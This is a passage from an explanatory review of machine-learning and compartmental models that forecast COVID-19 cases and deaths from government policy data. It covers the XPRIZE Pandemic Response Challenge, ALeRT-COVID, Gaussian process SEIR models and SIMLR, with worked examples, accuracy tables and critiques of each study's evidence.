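Roughly, $h$ is the growth factor the epidemic would have without the measures, and $q$ is the fraction by which the measures reduce it. The team put the delay between infection and detection at about two weeks, so a 21-day window should include the measures that affect today's count.

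The network predicts one day at a time. To look further ahead, the forecaster adds the predicted growth factor to the window, drops the oldest one, moves the policy window forward a day using a schedule of planned measures, and runs the network again.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 100,000 recorded cases and a seven-day average of 1,000, and the network returns $h=1.20$ and $q=0.10$ for the first day.

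- The growth factor is $0.90\times1.20=1.08$.
- Since 99% of the population has yet to catch the virus, the new seven-day average is $0.99\times1.08\times1{,}000=1{,}069$.
- The last seven days must therefore add up to 7,484, compared with 7,000 a day earlier. If the day that drops out of the average had 800 cases, the new day has $7{,}484-7{,}000+800=1{,}284$.

If the government closed schools on that first day, the policy window for the second day contains one stricter day, and $q$ rises to 0.12. The case branch, which now takes the predicted 1.08 as input as if it were data, returns $h=1.19$.

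- The growth factor is $0.88\times1.19=1.047$.
- Total cases have reached 101,284, which leaves 98.99% of the population, so the average becomes $0.9899\times1.047\times1{,}069=1{,}108$.
- The seven days add up to 7,758. If the day dropping out had 900 cases, the forecast is $7{,}758-7{,}484+900=1{,}174$.

With schools open and $q$ still at 0.10, the second day's forecast would have been 1,350. In this example the closure lowers the count after a single day, much sooner than reported cases could really respond. The design allows this, so the network has to learn the delay from the data.

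### Why stricter measures can't raise the next day's forecast

Governments tightened measures when cases were rising, so an unconstrained network could learn to associate strict measures with more cases. To prevent this, Miikkulainen and colleagues replaced each parameter of the policy branch with its absolute value after every training step, except for the bias (the constant term) in the last layer. Policy levels are never negative, so with no negative weights every gate in the LSTM opens wider as measures get stricter, and the memory and output can only grow. If every measure is at least as strict on each of the 21 days, $q$ is therefore at least as large and the predicted growth is the same or lower. The last bias must be allowed to go below zero, because otherwise $q$ would always be at least 0.5 and the network would predict that doing nothing cuts the growth factor by at least half.

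However, the guarantee covers only one day. From the second day on, the case branch takes the network's own predicted growth factors as input, and no constraint makes $h$ rise and fall with them. A stricter policy could in principle lower growth today and raise the forecast for next week, though this is probably rare, since low growth usually stays low. The constraint also doesn't apply when a country tightens one measure and loosens another, such as closing borders while opening schools.

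The constrained network also can't provide evidence that the measures work, because even if a measure is associated with more cases in the training data, the network can't learn an effect worse than zero. The roles of the branches aren't strictly separated either. After three weeks of lockdown, recent growth factors are already low, so the case branch can predict low growth by itself with $q$ close to zero.

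### Accuracy in May 2020

The team trained the network on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested it on the next 14 days, in the 20 countries with the most cases. They compared it with four standard methods at their default settings and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Method | Error in 14-day total | Mean rank (0 is best) | Error in next-day growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-branch network | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0.510 |
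| Linear regression | 0.64 | 1.63 | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 1.76 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 1.98 | 0.512 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 2.47 | 3.19 | 0.769 |

An error of 0.42 in the first column means that the predicted total for the fortnight differed from the true total by an average of 42% across countries. The network was the most accurate on every measure. The random forest predicted the next day almost as well, but its error over two weeks was more than twice as large. Small errors compound when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. For example, a growth factor 1% too high every day makes the daily count 15% too high after 14 days.

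The next-day errors look far too large for a quantity that is normally close to 1. Three different methods have errors of 0.51 or 0.52, so a few days of erratic reporting that no method could predict probably account for most of the error. In a separate exercise that removed outliers and kept only the 17 countries with the best predictions, the network's error was 0.034.

The comparison shows that this design beats off-the-shelf methods, but not that pooling or policy inputs helped, because the team didn't train the network on single countries or without the policy branch. They also didn't test a forecast that assumes no change.

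A forecast for Italy bears more directly on whether measures work the same everywhere. Miikkulainen and colleagues started it on 16 March 2020, with Italy under full lockdown, and the model predicted far fewer cases than Italy went on to have. They suggested that Italians may not have followed the rules strictly and that the population was older and more susceptible. The training data came from 20 countries at a later stage, so the forecast relied on how well lockdowns had worked elsewhere. The argument for learning from countries further ahead depends on whether a model trained on China would have worked for Iran and Italy, and the team left that question open.

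### Searching for policies with a learned predictor

The forecasts were mainly a means to find good policies. Miikkulainen and colleagues built a second network, which they called a prescriptor, that reads the last 21 growth factors and returns levels for the eight measures. Nobody knows the right answers, so they couldn't train it on examples. They used an evolutionary search instead:

1. Start with 250 prescriptors whose weights are random.
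2. Let each one set the day's measures, let the predictor work out the next day's growth, and repeat for 180 days in each of the 20 countries with the most deaths.
3. Score the prescriptor on the average number of predicted cases and on the average sum of the eight policy levels, which stands in for economic cost.
4. Keep the best, combine and randomly alter their weights to make new ones, and repeat for 110 generations.

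The search took about 72 hours on one machine and produced a Pareto front, which is a set of prescriptors that no other prescriptor beats on both scores. The prescriptors ranged from ones that imposed almost every restriction to ones that lifted almost all of them, which made predicted cases rise sharply. Those in between mostly kept restrictions on schools and workplaces and lifted the rest. Some alternated between weeks of opening and weeks of partial closure.

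The team concluded that prolonged contact matters more than casual contact. That may be true, but it is a result about the predictor, and a search of this kind favours any error in the predictor that makes a policy with few restrictions look effective. The predictor had the least data on such policies, since few countries had lifted most of their measures by May 2020, and the team's own uncertainty estimates widened sharply for them. Hardly any government had switched its school policy every week either, so the predicted benefit of alternating is an extrapolation. The cost score is also crude, assigning three points to closing every school and two to cancelling every public event, whatever they cost in reality.

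### The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge

An online demonstration of this system led to a competition, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19*. XPRIZE, which runs technology contests for large cash prizes, held the Pandemic Response Challenge with Cognizant from late 2020 to early 2021. The challenge drew 102 teams from 23 countries, according to Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*.

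In the first phase, each team wrote a program that predicted each region's daily new cases from a schedule of its policies. The 235 regions were mostly countries, plus the US states and the four parts of the UK. The schedule covered twelve OxCGRT indicators: the eight containment measures, information campaigns, testing, contact tracing and face coverings. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) allowed teams to use any method and any additional data. The organisers supplied the two-branch network as an example to build on.

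The teams had to submit by 22 December 2020 and could not change their submissions afterwards. The organisers then compared the forecasts with the cases reported up to 12 January 2021, so nobody could tune a model to the test data. The programs had no internet access and received case counts only up to the start of the evaluation, but they also received the policies that governments adopted after that, which made the test somewhat easier than live forecasting.

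For each region, XPRIZE ranked the teams by their cumulative error in the seven-day average of cases per 100,000 people, then averaged each team's ranks over all regions. This gives a small island as much weight as India. The ranks also don't show how large the errors were, so the best forecast in a region can still be a bad one. The judges also considered other qualities, such as innovation, openness and speed.

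In the second phase, 48 finalist teams wrote prescriptors that could propose up to ten policy schedules per region. The schedules could not be tested on real populations, so the organisers scored them with a standard predictor, counting how many rival schedules each one beat on both predicted cases and cost. Under the guidelines, this predictor was expected to combine the best first-phase entries with the organisers' own. *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, by Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, reports that the organisers used their baseline network instead. The scores therefore depended on that network's estimates of policy effects, including any errors.

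XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge* names Valencia IA4COVID19 from Spain and JSI vs COVID from Slovenia as the two winners, which received $250,000 each. JSI vs COVID combined an SEIR model with machine learning. The Valencian team, which included Lozano and colleagues, had the third-best mean rank for its forecasts. The judges gave somewhat more weight to the prescriptors than to the forecasts.

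The Valencian predictor kept the two-branch structure and the formula $(1-q)\times h$ but replaced the case branch with a bank of models. The team used k-means to group the regions by their curves of cases per 100,000 people, and the elbow method gave 15 clusters. One reference model worked well for 135 regions, and the team built eight more specialised models for clusters. They trained on the 20 countries with the most cases and tested on 236 regions by their count, so most regions contributed no training data.

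| Model | Error, 3 weeks | Mean rank, 3 weeks | Error, 180 days | Mean rank, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 157.9 | 2.11 | 935.3 | 2.30 |
| Valencia without clusters | 138.2 | 2.14 | 825.4 | 1.83 |
| Valencia with clusters | 126.3 | 1.75 | 803.6 | 1.87 |

Clustering reduced the error, measured in cases per 100,000 people, by 9% at three weeks but by only 3% at 180 days, where it slightly worsened the mean rank. Most of the long-range gain over the baseline came from a better shared network. The clusters were based on case curves and affected only the case branch. All regions shared the same policy branch, so even this partly clustered model was built on the assumption that measures work the same way everywhere.

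While working on prescriptors, Lozano and colleagues found that if they held any set of measures fixed for about 21 days, the predicted growth factor settled at the same value in every region, whatever the starting date. The likely reason is that after 21 days the case window contains only the network's own predictions. The network has no input that identifies the country, so it repeatedly applies the same function to the same policy levels until the starting point no longer matters. The team called this the $R_n$ synchronisation principle. Instead of searching all 7,776,000 combinations of the twelve policy levels, they used the principle to tabulate the final growth factor for 54,652 of them and chose from the table.

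That was clever for the contest, but it is worrying in a forecasting model because it implies that the same lockdown would eventually produce the same growth factor in Qatar and in Norway. After that, only the correction for people already infected could make the two countries' case curves differ.

One finalist used no neural forecaster at all. Sameni (2021), in *Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions*, applied the same simple compartmental model to every region and let policy act through the contagion rate $\alpha$:

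$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\gamma\,\bigl(m(u)-\alpha\bigr)$$

Here $u$ is the list of twelve policy levels, and $m(u)$ is the contagion rate that those levels imply in the long run. The function $m$ is monotonic, which serves the same purpose as the restricted weights in the two-branch network. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha$ moves towards $m(u)$, so the model explicitly includes the delay between a measure and its effect. Sameni then used optimal control theory to find the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of infections and policy cost.

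After the contest, Meyerson and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the 169 submitted prescriptors and used the networks as the starting population for another evolutionary search. The evolved prescriptors improved on about 75% of the imitations' Pareto front. The search again scored every policy on the contest's reference predictor, so the improvement is in predicted cases and is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of each measure's effect.

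### Forecasts over several months

The contest's live test lasted three weeks. Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2021) had entered and at one point ranked fifth on the leaderboard. Eleven months later, in *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic*, they asked whether designs that had done well in January 2021 would still do well over longer periods if retrained on newer data.

They compared four models, each trained on all countries with the twelve policy inputs. One was the organisers' network, and another was a single LSTM that read cases and policies together. The other two, an LSTM and a transformer, also received the susceptible, infected and recovered shares of the population and each country's scores on six cultural scales, such as individualism. A transformer is a newer type of network that reads the whole input window at once. The culture scores were meant to capture differences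 in how people respond to rules, which the organisers' network ignores.

The team trained on January to July 2020 to forecast August to December, then trained on all of 2020 to forecast January to April 2021. The transformer had the lowest error in both experiments, but only slightly, and the team judged accuracy over several months to be "still very low". Their maps mark a region in red when its cumulative error reaches 8,000 cases per 100,000 people. Over the five months of the first forecast, that is an average error of about 52 cases per 100,000 people a day.

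The models received the real policy levels throughout, so bad guesses about future policy can't explain these errors. Zehtabian and colleagues point to new variants, vaccines, better treatments and fatigue with the rules, all of which changed the relationship between policy and cases. They also found that models tuned to forecast days or weeks ahead can become very inaccurate over months, and that the compartmental inputs were useful mainly for preventing runaway errors. They concluded that culture clearly matters but that nobody yet has a rigorous way to include it.

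The result shows a limit to the argument from countries further ahead. Pooling can't supply examples of events that are new everywhere. In July 2020 no European country had been through an autumn wave of COVID-19, and in December 2020 no country had seen what a mass vaccination campaign does to case counts. But all four models were global, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a model trained on one country or a cluster of countries would have done better.

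### Training on countries ahead, then adapting to the target

Transfer learning benefits from other countries' data without assuming that one set of parameters suits every country. The forecaster trains a source model on countries with plenty of data, then freezes part of it and retrains the rest on the target country. ALeRT-COVID, a 2020 model, uses this method to forecast under lockdown.

Its developers counted a country as a source if its epidemic had lasted more than 84 days and it had lifted its lockdown more than 14 days earlier. By 31 May 2020, eleven countries qualified, among them Austria, China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Oman. The developers treated Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, separately from the rest of China, which gave 893 training examples in all. The remaining 72 countries were targets, with 32 to 104 examples each.

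The model reads seven days of cumulative cases per million people and predicts the cumulative figure seven days later. An LSTM processes the case counts and returns an output $h_\tau$ for each day, and an attention layer gives each day a weight $\alpha_\tau$ according to how useful it is for the forecast. A separate small network reads the same cases together with the lockdown record, which is simply on or off for each day, and returns an adjustment $g_t$:

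$$\hat c_{t+7}=\sum_{\tau=t-6}^{t}\alpha_\tau h_\tau+g_t$$

The developers did not allow positive weights on the lockdown inputs, so that a lockdown couldn't raise the forecast. For each target country, they kept the LSTM fixed, retrained the attention layer and the lockdown network on the first 80% of the country's data, and tested on the last 20%.

| Model | Transfer | Lockdown input | Mean MAPE | Targets with error below 10% |
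|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | no | no | 11.8% | 53 of 72 |
| LSTM | no | no | 10.0% | 49 |
| LSTM | yes | no | 7.7% | 55 |
| LSTM | yes | yes | 6.0% | 58 |
| ALeRT-COVID (with attention) | yes | yes | 5.0% | 64 |

Transfer reduced the LSTM's error by 23%, and the lockdown input reduced it by another 22%. Transfer helped most where data were scarce, which is where the argument for it is strongest. In Sierra Leone, which had only 52 days of data, the error fell from 20.2% to 5.8%. The test covered 72 countries, so the evidence is much broader than that from the Qatar studies.

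As in the 2021 Qatar study, the target is a cumulative total, which makes the errors look small. The developers don't report the error of a forecast of no growth, and ALeRT-COVID's average error of 5.0% could amount to missing most of a week's new cases in a country where the epidemic had slowed. They also didn't try other sets of source countries, so the test can't show whether it mattered that the source countries were ahead or whether any additional data would have helped. The study of Cyprus by Komodromos and colleagues comes closer to answering that question.

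Results from two countries that the developers single out weakly support the lockdown input. The Netherlands eased its lockdown on 19 May, and the input raised the plain LSTM's error there from 2.0% to 3.3%, though the full model's error was lower, at 0.7%. In Singapore the input lowered the LSTM's error from 6.2% to 5.8%. But Singapore lifted its lockdown on 1 June, after the data end, so the improvement can't have come from including the reopening in the input.

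The choice of source countries may also have introduced a bias. Countries that had ended their lockdowns by mid-May 2020 had mostly brought their first wave under control, so the source model learned about reopening mainly from places where it was fairly safe. Pooling also brings in differences in how countries count cases. *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* describes models that link web searches for symptoms to confirmed cases. They were trained on Italy, because its epidemic was ahead, and then applied to other countries. Their estimates reflect Italy's clinical reporting, and a country that tested more or less widely would have recorded different numbers for the same epidemic.

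ALeRT-COVID also reports what-if queries that switch the lockdown on or off for the last week of May and compare the predicted new cases for the first week of June. Ending the lockdown roughly doubled the predicted cases in Brazil and Chile, keeping it roughly halved them in Nepal and Bolivia, and the effect was moderate in Israel and Luxembourg. As with the Qatar queries, the timing is implausible, because a policy change in the last week of May could hardly have doubled the reported count by 7 June.

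## The case for letting each country respond differently to the same policy

A model that assumes a policy has the same effect in every country can't account for places where it works less well, as may have happened in Italy in March 2020. A stay-at-home order plausibly reduces contact a lot where many people can work from home and few live with grandparents, but less where people depend on each day's earnings or the police don't enforce the order.

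Suppose $R_t$ is 1.8 in two countries and both issue the same order. The order halves transmission in the first, where $R_t$ falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. In the second, it cuts transmission by a quarter, and $R_t$ falls only to 1.35. A global model that learns the average effect, a cut of 37.5%, predicts an $R_t$ of about 1.13 for both. It wrongly predicts growth in the first country and greatly underestimates growth in the second.

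Training on each country alone avoids this error, but a country in its first lockdown has no data from which to estimate the effect. Partial pooling is a compromise between these two approaches. (The extra flexibility can also do harm. In a later comparison on the G7 countries, country-specific terms made forecasts worse.)

The second part of the argument is that policy should act on the model's transmission rate $\beta$, not directly on case counts. Closing schools reduces contact, but the effect on cases depends on how many people are infectious and how many are immune at the time. The SIR or SEIR equations calculate that effect from $\beta$, so the model only has to learn from data how policy changes $\beta$. This is much easier with a short record than learning how policy changes case counts.

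### Gaussian processes

Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *When and How to Lift the Lockdown*, built a model on both parts of the argument. Its main tool is the Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from a few measurements without assuming a formula for its shape, such as a straight line. The modeller instead chooses a kernel, a rule for how closely the function's values at two points should resemble each other. The textbook chapter *Gaussian processes* describes this one as perhaps the most common:

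$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The distance between the points is $\lVert x-x'\rVert$, $s^2$ sets how much the function varies overall, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Given some measurements, the method estimates the function at every other point and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

For example, suppose each point is a country and the function gives its reproduction number under some policy. The average is 1.5, and one country has a measured value of 1.1. With $\ell=1$, a country at distance 0.5 from the measured one has a correlation of 0.88 with it, so its estimate is $1.5-0.88\times0.4=1.15$, and the standard deviation falls by 53%. For a country at distance 2, the correlation is only 0.14, so the estimate is 1.45 and the standard deviation falls by 1%.

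The partial pooling formula from earlier has a single mean $\mu$, so it pulls every country's estimate towards the same average, whereas a Gaussian process pulls each estimate mainly towards those of similar countries.

### One death curve per country and one shared function

Qian and colleagues' compartmental Gaussian process model forecasts daily deaths instead of cases, because confirmed case counts depend heavily on how much a country tests. The data cover 170 countries from 22 January to 8 May 2020.

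The upper layer is a Gaussian process shared by all countries. Each input combines 35 features of a country, such as median age, population density and health spending, with nine on/off policy indicators, the same nine measures as in the stringency index. The outputs are the parameters of an SEIR model for that country. For the transmission rate of country $i$ on day $t$,

$$\beta_i(t)=2\bar\beta\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(f(X_i,p_i(t))\bigr)$$

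where $f$ is the shared function, $X_i$ the features, $p_i(t)$ the policies in force and $\bar\beta$ a reference value from early data on Wuhan. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $\beta$ can't exceed twice the reference value. If $f$ is 0, $\beta$ equals the reference, and if $f$ is −1.1, it is half of that. The reproduction number follows from it:

$$R_{0,i}(t)=\frac{\sigma}{\mu_i+\sigma}\cdot\frac{\beta_i(t)}{\mu_i+\gamma_i}$$

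Here $1/\sigma$ is the incubation period, $\gamma_i$ the recovery rate and $\mu_i$ the mortality rate. Epidemiologists normally use $R_0$ to describe how a virus spreads in a fully susceptible population before any measures are taken, but in this model $R_0$ changes with policy.

The lower layer solves the SEIR equations with these parameters to get a death curve for each country, then centers a second Gaussian process on that curve. The second process corrects the forecast where recorded deaths departed from the curve. This correction fades after the last recorded data, so a long-range forecast is essentially the SEIR curve.

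A country with few deaths gets its parameters almost entirely from the shared function, and so from countries with similar features and policies. Qian and colleagues give the example of using Sweden's experience to predict Norway's deaths under a looser policy. As deaths accumulate, a country's own data have more influence on its parameters. All 170 countries contribute in proportion to their similarity, so the method doesn't need to sort them into groups, as the clustering in the Qatar studies does.

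The result depends on which countries count as similar. The 35 features include forest area and the incidence of HIV. If the model uses one length-scale for all of them, a difference in forest area counts as much as a difference in age when it compares two countries.

### Accuracy in spring 2020

Qian and colleagues compared their forecasts with published ones from Imperial College London, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and YYG, a model by the independent forecaster Youyang Gu. The table gives the mean absolute error in daily deaths for forecasts made on 25 April 2020.

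| Country | Qian, 14 days | Imperial | IHME | YYG | Qian, 30 days | IHME | YYG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 139 | 149 | 753 | 50 | 481 | 957 | 365 |
| UK | 58 | 164 | 288 | 178 | 231 | 259 | 140 |
| Italy | 78 | 63 | 202 | 87 | 55 | 179 | 90 |
| Germany | 30 | 51 | 54 | 70 | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| Spain | 125 | 88 | 133 | 82 | 83 | 140 | 81 |
| France | 26 | 85 | 148 | 124 | 104 | 150 | 153 |
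| Netherlands | 11 | 29 | 83 | 34 | 32 | – | 45 |
| Sweden | 11 | 34 | 35 | 32 | 34 | 118 | 38 |
| Portugal | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The model had the lowest error in six of the nine countries at each horizon. It did badly in the United States, where its 14-day error was about three times YYG's.

The team also forecast total US deaths from 28 March, 11 April and 25 April. Over 14 days, the model's errors were 1,396, 4,518 and 611 deaths, compared with 2,289, 10,129 and 9,999 for IHME. A different rival beat the model on each of the last two dates, once slightly and once clearly. A plain SEIR model without the Gaussian process had errors of 4,822, 24,189 and 21,314, so the equations alone forecast poorly.

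To test the value of pooling, Qian and colleagues trained the same model on one country at a time. For the United States, pooling reduced the error in five of six comparisons. Their *Appendix for "When and How to Lift the Lockdown"* gives results for other countries, here as the error in total deaths over two weeks from 25 April:

| Country | Own data only | All 170 countries |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5,246 | 485 |
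| Brazil | 3,011 | 298 |
| UK | 1,755 | 761 |
| Netherlands | 850 | 47 |
| India | 241 | 420 |
| Russia | 229 | 307 |
| Egypt | 25 | 93 |

Partial pooling should help most where data are scarce, and it did improve the forecasts for Brazil. But it made them worse for India, Russia and Egypt, which were also early in their epidemics. This may be because most of the deaths the model could learn from in April 2020 had occurred in Western Europe and the United States.

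The errors for France and Brazil also suggest that the single-country version was a weak baseline. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *When and How to Lift the Lockdown* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the ablation shows that sharing data helps or only that a model this flexible overfits when trained on a single country. Another pointed out that the comparison models didn't use the extra country features, which might account for some of the gain. A third concern, that the model learned from death counts revised after the forecast date, mattered little. According to the paper's appendix, the US total for 25 April had changed by 0.88% by 8 May, and most countries' totals hadn't changed at all.

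### Different slopes for the UK and Italy

Qian and colleagues plotted their model's $R_0$ against the stringency index for the UK and Italy and found different slopes. In the model, the same increase in stringency reduces transmission by different amounts in the two countries. They call this a major source of their gain over the Imperial model, which assumes that a measure has the same effect in every country. They may be right, but they didn't check by retraining their own model with the same policy effects in every country. Each slope is also based on little more than one change in policy, because by 8 May both countries had tightened sharply once and had barely begun to reopen.

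The appendix lists the country features that correlate with the lockdown effect. The correlation was 0.73 for the share of deaths from communicable diseases and −0.62 for access to electricity. If "effect" means the change in $R_0$, so that a strong effect is a large negative number, lockdowns lowered $R_0$ more in richer countries. The p-values imply that most of these correlations come from about 33 countries, not all 170.

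Richer countries also had a higher $R_0$ before lockdown, which is a simpler explanation than a different response to lockdown. If lockdown halves transmission everywhere, $R_0$ falls by 1.5 in a country that starts at 3 and by 1 in a country that starts at 2. The starting values are themselves doubtful. $R_0$ before lockdown correlated at 0.73 with the share of people who had soap and water at home, though having soap doesn't make a virus spread faster. (The p-value implies that this correlation is based on only eight countries.) Richer countries had more air travel and probably recorded early COVID-19 deaths more completely, and either could make their outbreaks look faster. Some of the learned differences between countries may therefore reflect how outbreaks began and how officials counted deaths.

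The model can also simulate alternative policies. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 13,827 lives in the UK by 8 May, and that locking down a week later would have led to 22,405 more deaths. Nobody can check those figures, but the team's summer forecasts can be compared with what happened. The model forecast that daily deaths would level off at around 200 under the government's reopening plan, and would fall below 100 only in August even if the lockdown stayed in place. The UK did reopen in stages, and daily deaths in August averaged fewer than 20. Yet the same model had the lowest 14-day error of the four for the UK.

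### SIMLR and the prediction of policy changes

*SIMLR* (Vega, Flores and Greiner, 2021) also has policy act through the parameters of an epidemic model, but in a much simpler way. It fits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately to each week of a region's data. Fitted in hindsight, an SIR model with weekly parameters matches several waves of US cases almost perfectly, while one with fixed parameters fits badly even on the data used to choose them. Forecasting is harder because next week's parameters are unknown, so SIMLR extrapolates them from the last three weeks.

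Extrapolation fails when the trend in cases turns, and SIMLR treats a policy change as a sign that the trend will turn two to four weeks later. It tracks the OxCGRT indicators for workplace closing, stay-at-home requirements and cancelled public events. It extrapolates unless one of them has changed, in which case it sets $\beta$ and $\gamma$ so that next week's new cases equal this week's. The policy record therefore determines when the model stops extrapolating, but not how much transmission falls. In Alberta, for example, cases were still rising when the government changed its policy in week 20 of the test. SIMLR switched to a flat forecast, which was closer than extrapolation when the trend turned in week 22.

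For forecasts three or four weeks ahead, the model also has to predict what the government will do, and it uses two quantities for this:

- The pressure to act depends on the number of new cases per 100,000 people and on how fast that number is changing.
- The willingness to act depends on the time since the last change. Its probability is 10% after one week, 50% after four and almost 100% after six.

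When a government is both under pressure and willing, the probability of a change is 75% or 80%, depending on its direction. The model then averages the flat forecast and the extrapolation, weighted by the probability that the trend turns. Vega and colleagues set these probabilities by hand, because a region changes its policies too rarely for a model to learn them.

In tests on the United States and the six largest Canadian provinces, SIMLR made a new forecast each week for 39 weeks, from 26 July 2020 to 1 May 2021. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was consistently lower than that of either the extrapolation or the flat forecast alone.

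Vega and colleagues also compared SIMLR's forecasts for the United States with those of 18 models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams. SIMLR and the hub's LNQ-ens1 had the lowest mean absolute percentage error, with no significant difference between them. The comparison somewhat favours SIMLR, because the hub's teams submitted their forecasts in real time, while Vega and colleagues chose their probabilities knowing how those waves had gone.

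Only five of the 19 models, SIMLR among them, beat the flat forecast three to four weeks ahead. Turning points seem to be much of the problem. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, according to UMass Amherst, whose researchers run the hub. In September 2021, the hub stopped issuing official ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead.

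### Recovering the transmission rate from case counts

SIMLR contains no estimate of how much a measure reduces transmission. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies*, estimated the link from US data, in four steps:

1. Convert reported cases into the number of people incubating the virus, $E$. The team assumed that 70% of infections are asymptomatic and go unreported, and that incubation lasts 14 days on average. A count of 1,000 cases a day then implies $1{,}000\times14/0.3$, or about 46,700 people incubating.
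2. Run the epidemic equations forward from day to day to fill in the numbers of people who are susceptible ($S$), infectious with symptoms ($I$) and infectious without them ($A$).
3. Solve for the transmission rate that must have produced each day's drop in $S$, where $N$ is the population:

$$\beta_k=\frac{N\,(S_k-S_{k+1})}{S_k\,(I_k+0.1E_k+0.5A_k)}$$

4. Train a gradient boosting model to predict $\log\beta$ from the day's policy levels.

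Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree groups the days by criteria such as whether limits on gatherings were above a certain level, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The team used 1,000 trees and 13 OxCGRT indicators, averaged across the US states and weighted by population. To make a forecast, they gave the trees the policy levels for the next 35 days and put the resulting $\beta$ into the equations.

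The team trained on data from 4 April 2020 up to 18 different end dates and forecast the 35 days after each date. In *From policy to prediction* (2022), they added vaccinated groups to the equations and ran 15 later tests. Some versions also used Google's data on how much people moved.

| Average MAPE of 35-day forecasts | July to December 2020 | November 2020 to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies only | 26.6% | 34.4% |
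| Mobility only | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Mobility and some policies | 25.7% | 21.1% |

With policies only, the error in single tests varied widely around the average, from 4.9% to 70.1% in the first study and from 4.7% to 128.0% in the second. The worst test covered 16 January to 19 February 2021, when US cases were falling fast from their winter peak and the forecast was on average more than twice the true count. Some of the accurate forecasts may be partly due to luck. Even in the second study's best tests, the error in $\beta$ was above 25%, so errors on different days must have partly cancelled out.

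The averages also overstate how accurate live forecasts would be, because the trees received the policies that governments later adopted and, where mobility was an input, people's actual movements over the next five weeks. The team also chose the boosting model's settings by their average error on the same test periods. Neither study compares its models with a flat forecast, which is a serious gap because few hub models beat one.

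The gradient-boosted models are trained only on United States data, and SIMLR fits each region's parameters to that region's own data. Both approaches represent the effect of policy through an epidemic model, but of these models, only Qian and colleagues' also shares information between countries.

### What the epidemic equations assume

An epidemic model can't predict more infections than there are people, and its outbreaks end on their own if transmission stays constant. If $R_0$ is 2, the number of infectious people starts to fall once half the population has had the virus. These limits are probably why compartmental inputs prevented runaway errors in Zehtabian and colleagues' global models.

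The limit is only as accurate as the assumed number of people still susceptible, which differs between models. The United States had confirmed about 20.6 million cases by the end of 2020. SIMLR moves only reported cases out of the susceptible group, which implies that about 6% of the population had been infected. Wang and colleagues assume that 30% of infections are reported, which implies 21%.

Any error in the estimated number of past infections affects the recovered transmission rate, $\beta$. Suppose that only one infection in six was reported, so that 37% of Americans had already had the virus. The susceptible share would be 63% instead of 79%, and immunity would be reducing new infections by a further 21%. Wang and colleagues' method would attribute that reduction to a lower $\beta$, and the trees would link the lower value to whatever policies were in force. This error would be in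 addition to any confounding.

Assuming a constant reporting rate causes a similar problem. When a country expands testing, it finds more of its infections, and the estimated $\beta$ rises for a while even if the virus is spreading no faster. Testing policy was the second most influential input, after limits on gatherings, in one of Wang and colleagues' main examples. Qian and colleagues used deaths instead, which avoids the dependence on testing, but the estimates then depend on how completely each country records its deaths and on the assumed mortality rate.

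All of these models also assume that people who recover can't catch the virus again. That was a reasonable simplification in 2020, but reinfection became common when the Omicron variant spread in late 2021. These models can fit another large wave in a population where many people have already been infected only by raising $\beta$, as if people had suddenly started meeting more often. A purely statistical model could at least have learned from the first countries Omicron reached that such a wave is possible.

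## Do policy inputs reduce forecast error?

Researchers who disagree about pooling data across countries mostly agree on giving their models policy data. The argument is that cases change after governments change a policy, so policy data should give early warning of a turn in the case curve. A model that only extrapolates recent cases misses such turns.

Recent case counts already reflect the policies of earlier weeks, so the policy record may add little to them. A forecast several weeks ahead also depends on measures that governments haven't adopted yet, which the record can't include.

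### How much a policy record can add

The delay between a measure and its effect on reported cases determines how strong each objection is. Suppose the delay is $L$ days and the forecast looks $h$ days ahead. Measures adopted more than $L$ days ago already show in the counts, and measures adopted fewer than $L$ days before the target date come too late to affect it. The policy record can therefore add information about only $\min(h,L)$ days of measures, and the forecast also depends on $\max(0,h-L)$ days of policy that nobody knows yet. With a ten-day delay and a forecast made on 1 October, the dates are:

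| Target date | Adopted, but not yet visible in cases | Not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 22 to 28 September | none |
| 15 October | 22 September to 1 October | 2 to 5 October |
| 22 October | 22 September to 1 October | 2 to 12 October |

If a government changes its policy once every six weeks, the chance that a change falls in the middle column is about 17% for the 7-day forecast and 24% for the other two. So on most days the policy record contains no new information. Policy data could greatly improve the few forecasts made just after a change and still barely lower the average error, which is what most papers report.

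The real window is somewhat wider than this, because the delay varies from person to person and a new trend takes more than a few days to show in noisy counts. But a model trained only on case data also learns how governments usually react to rising cases, so part of the policy record adds no new information.

### A test on the G7 countries

*Deep Neural Network Estimation in Panel Data Models* (Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues, 2023) provides the most thorough test. It forecasts daily new cases per 100,000 people in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, using data from April 2020 to December 2022, with counts smoothed by a seven-day average.

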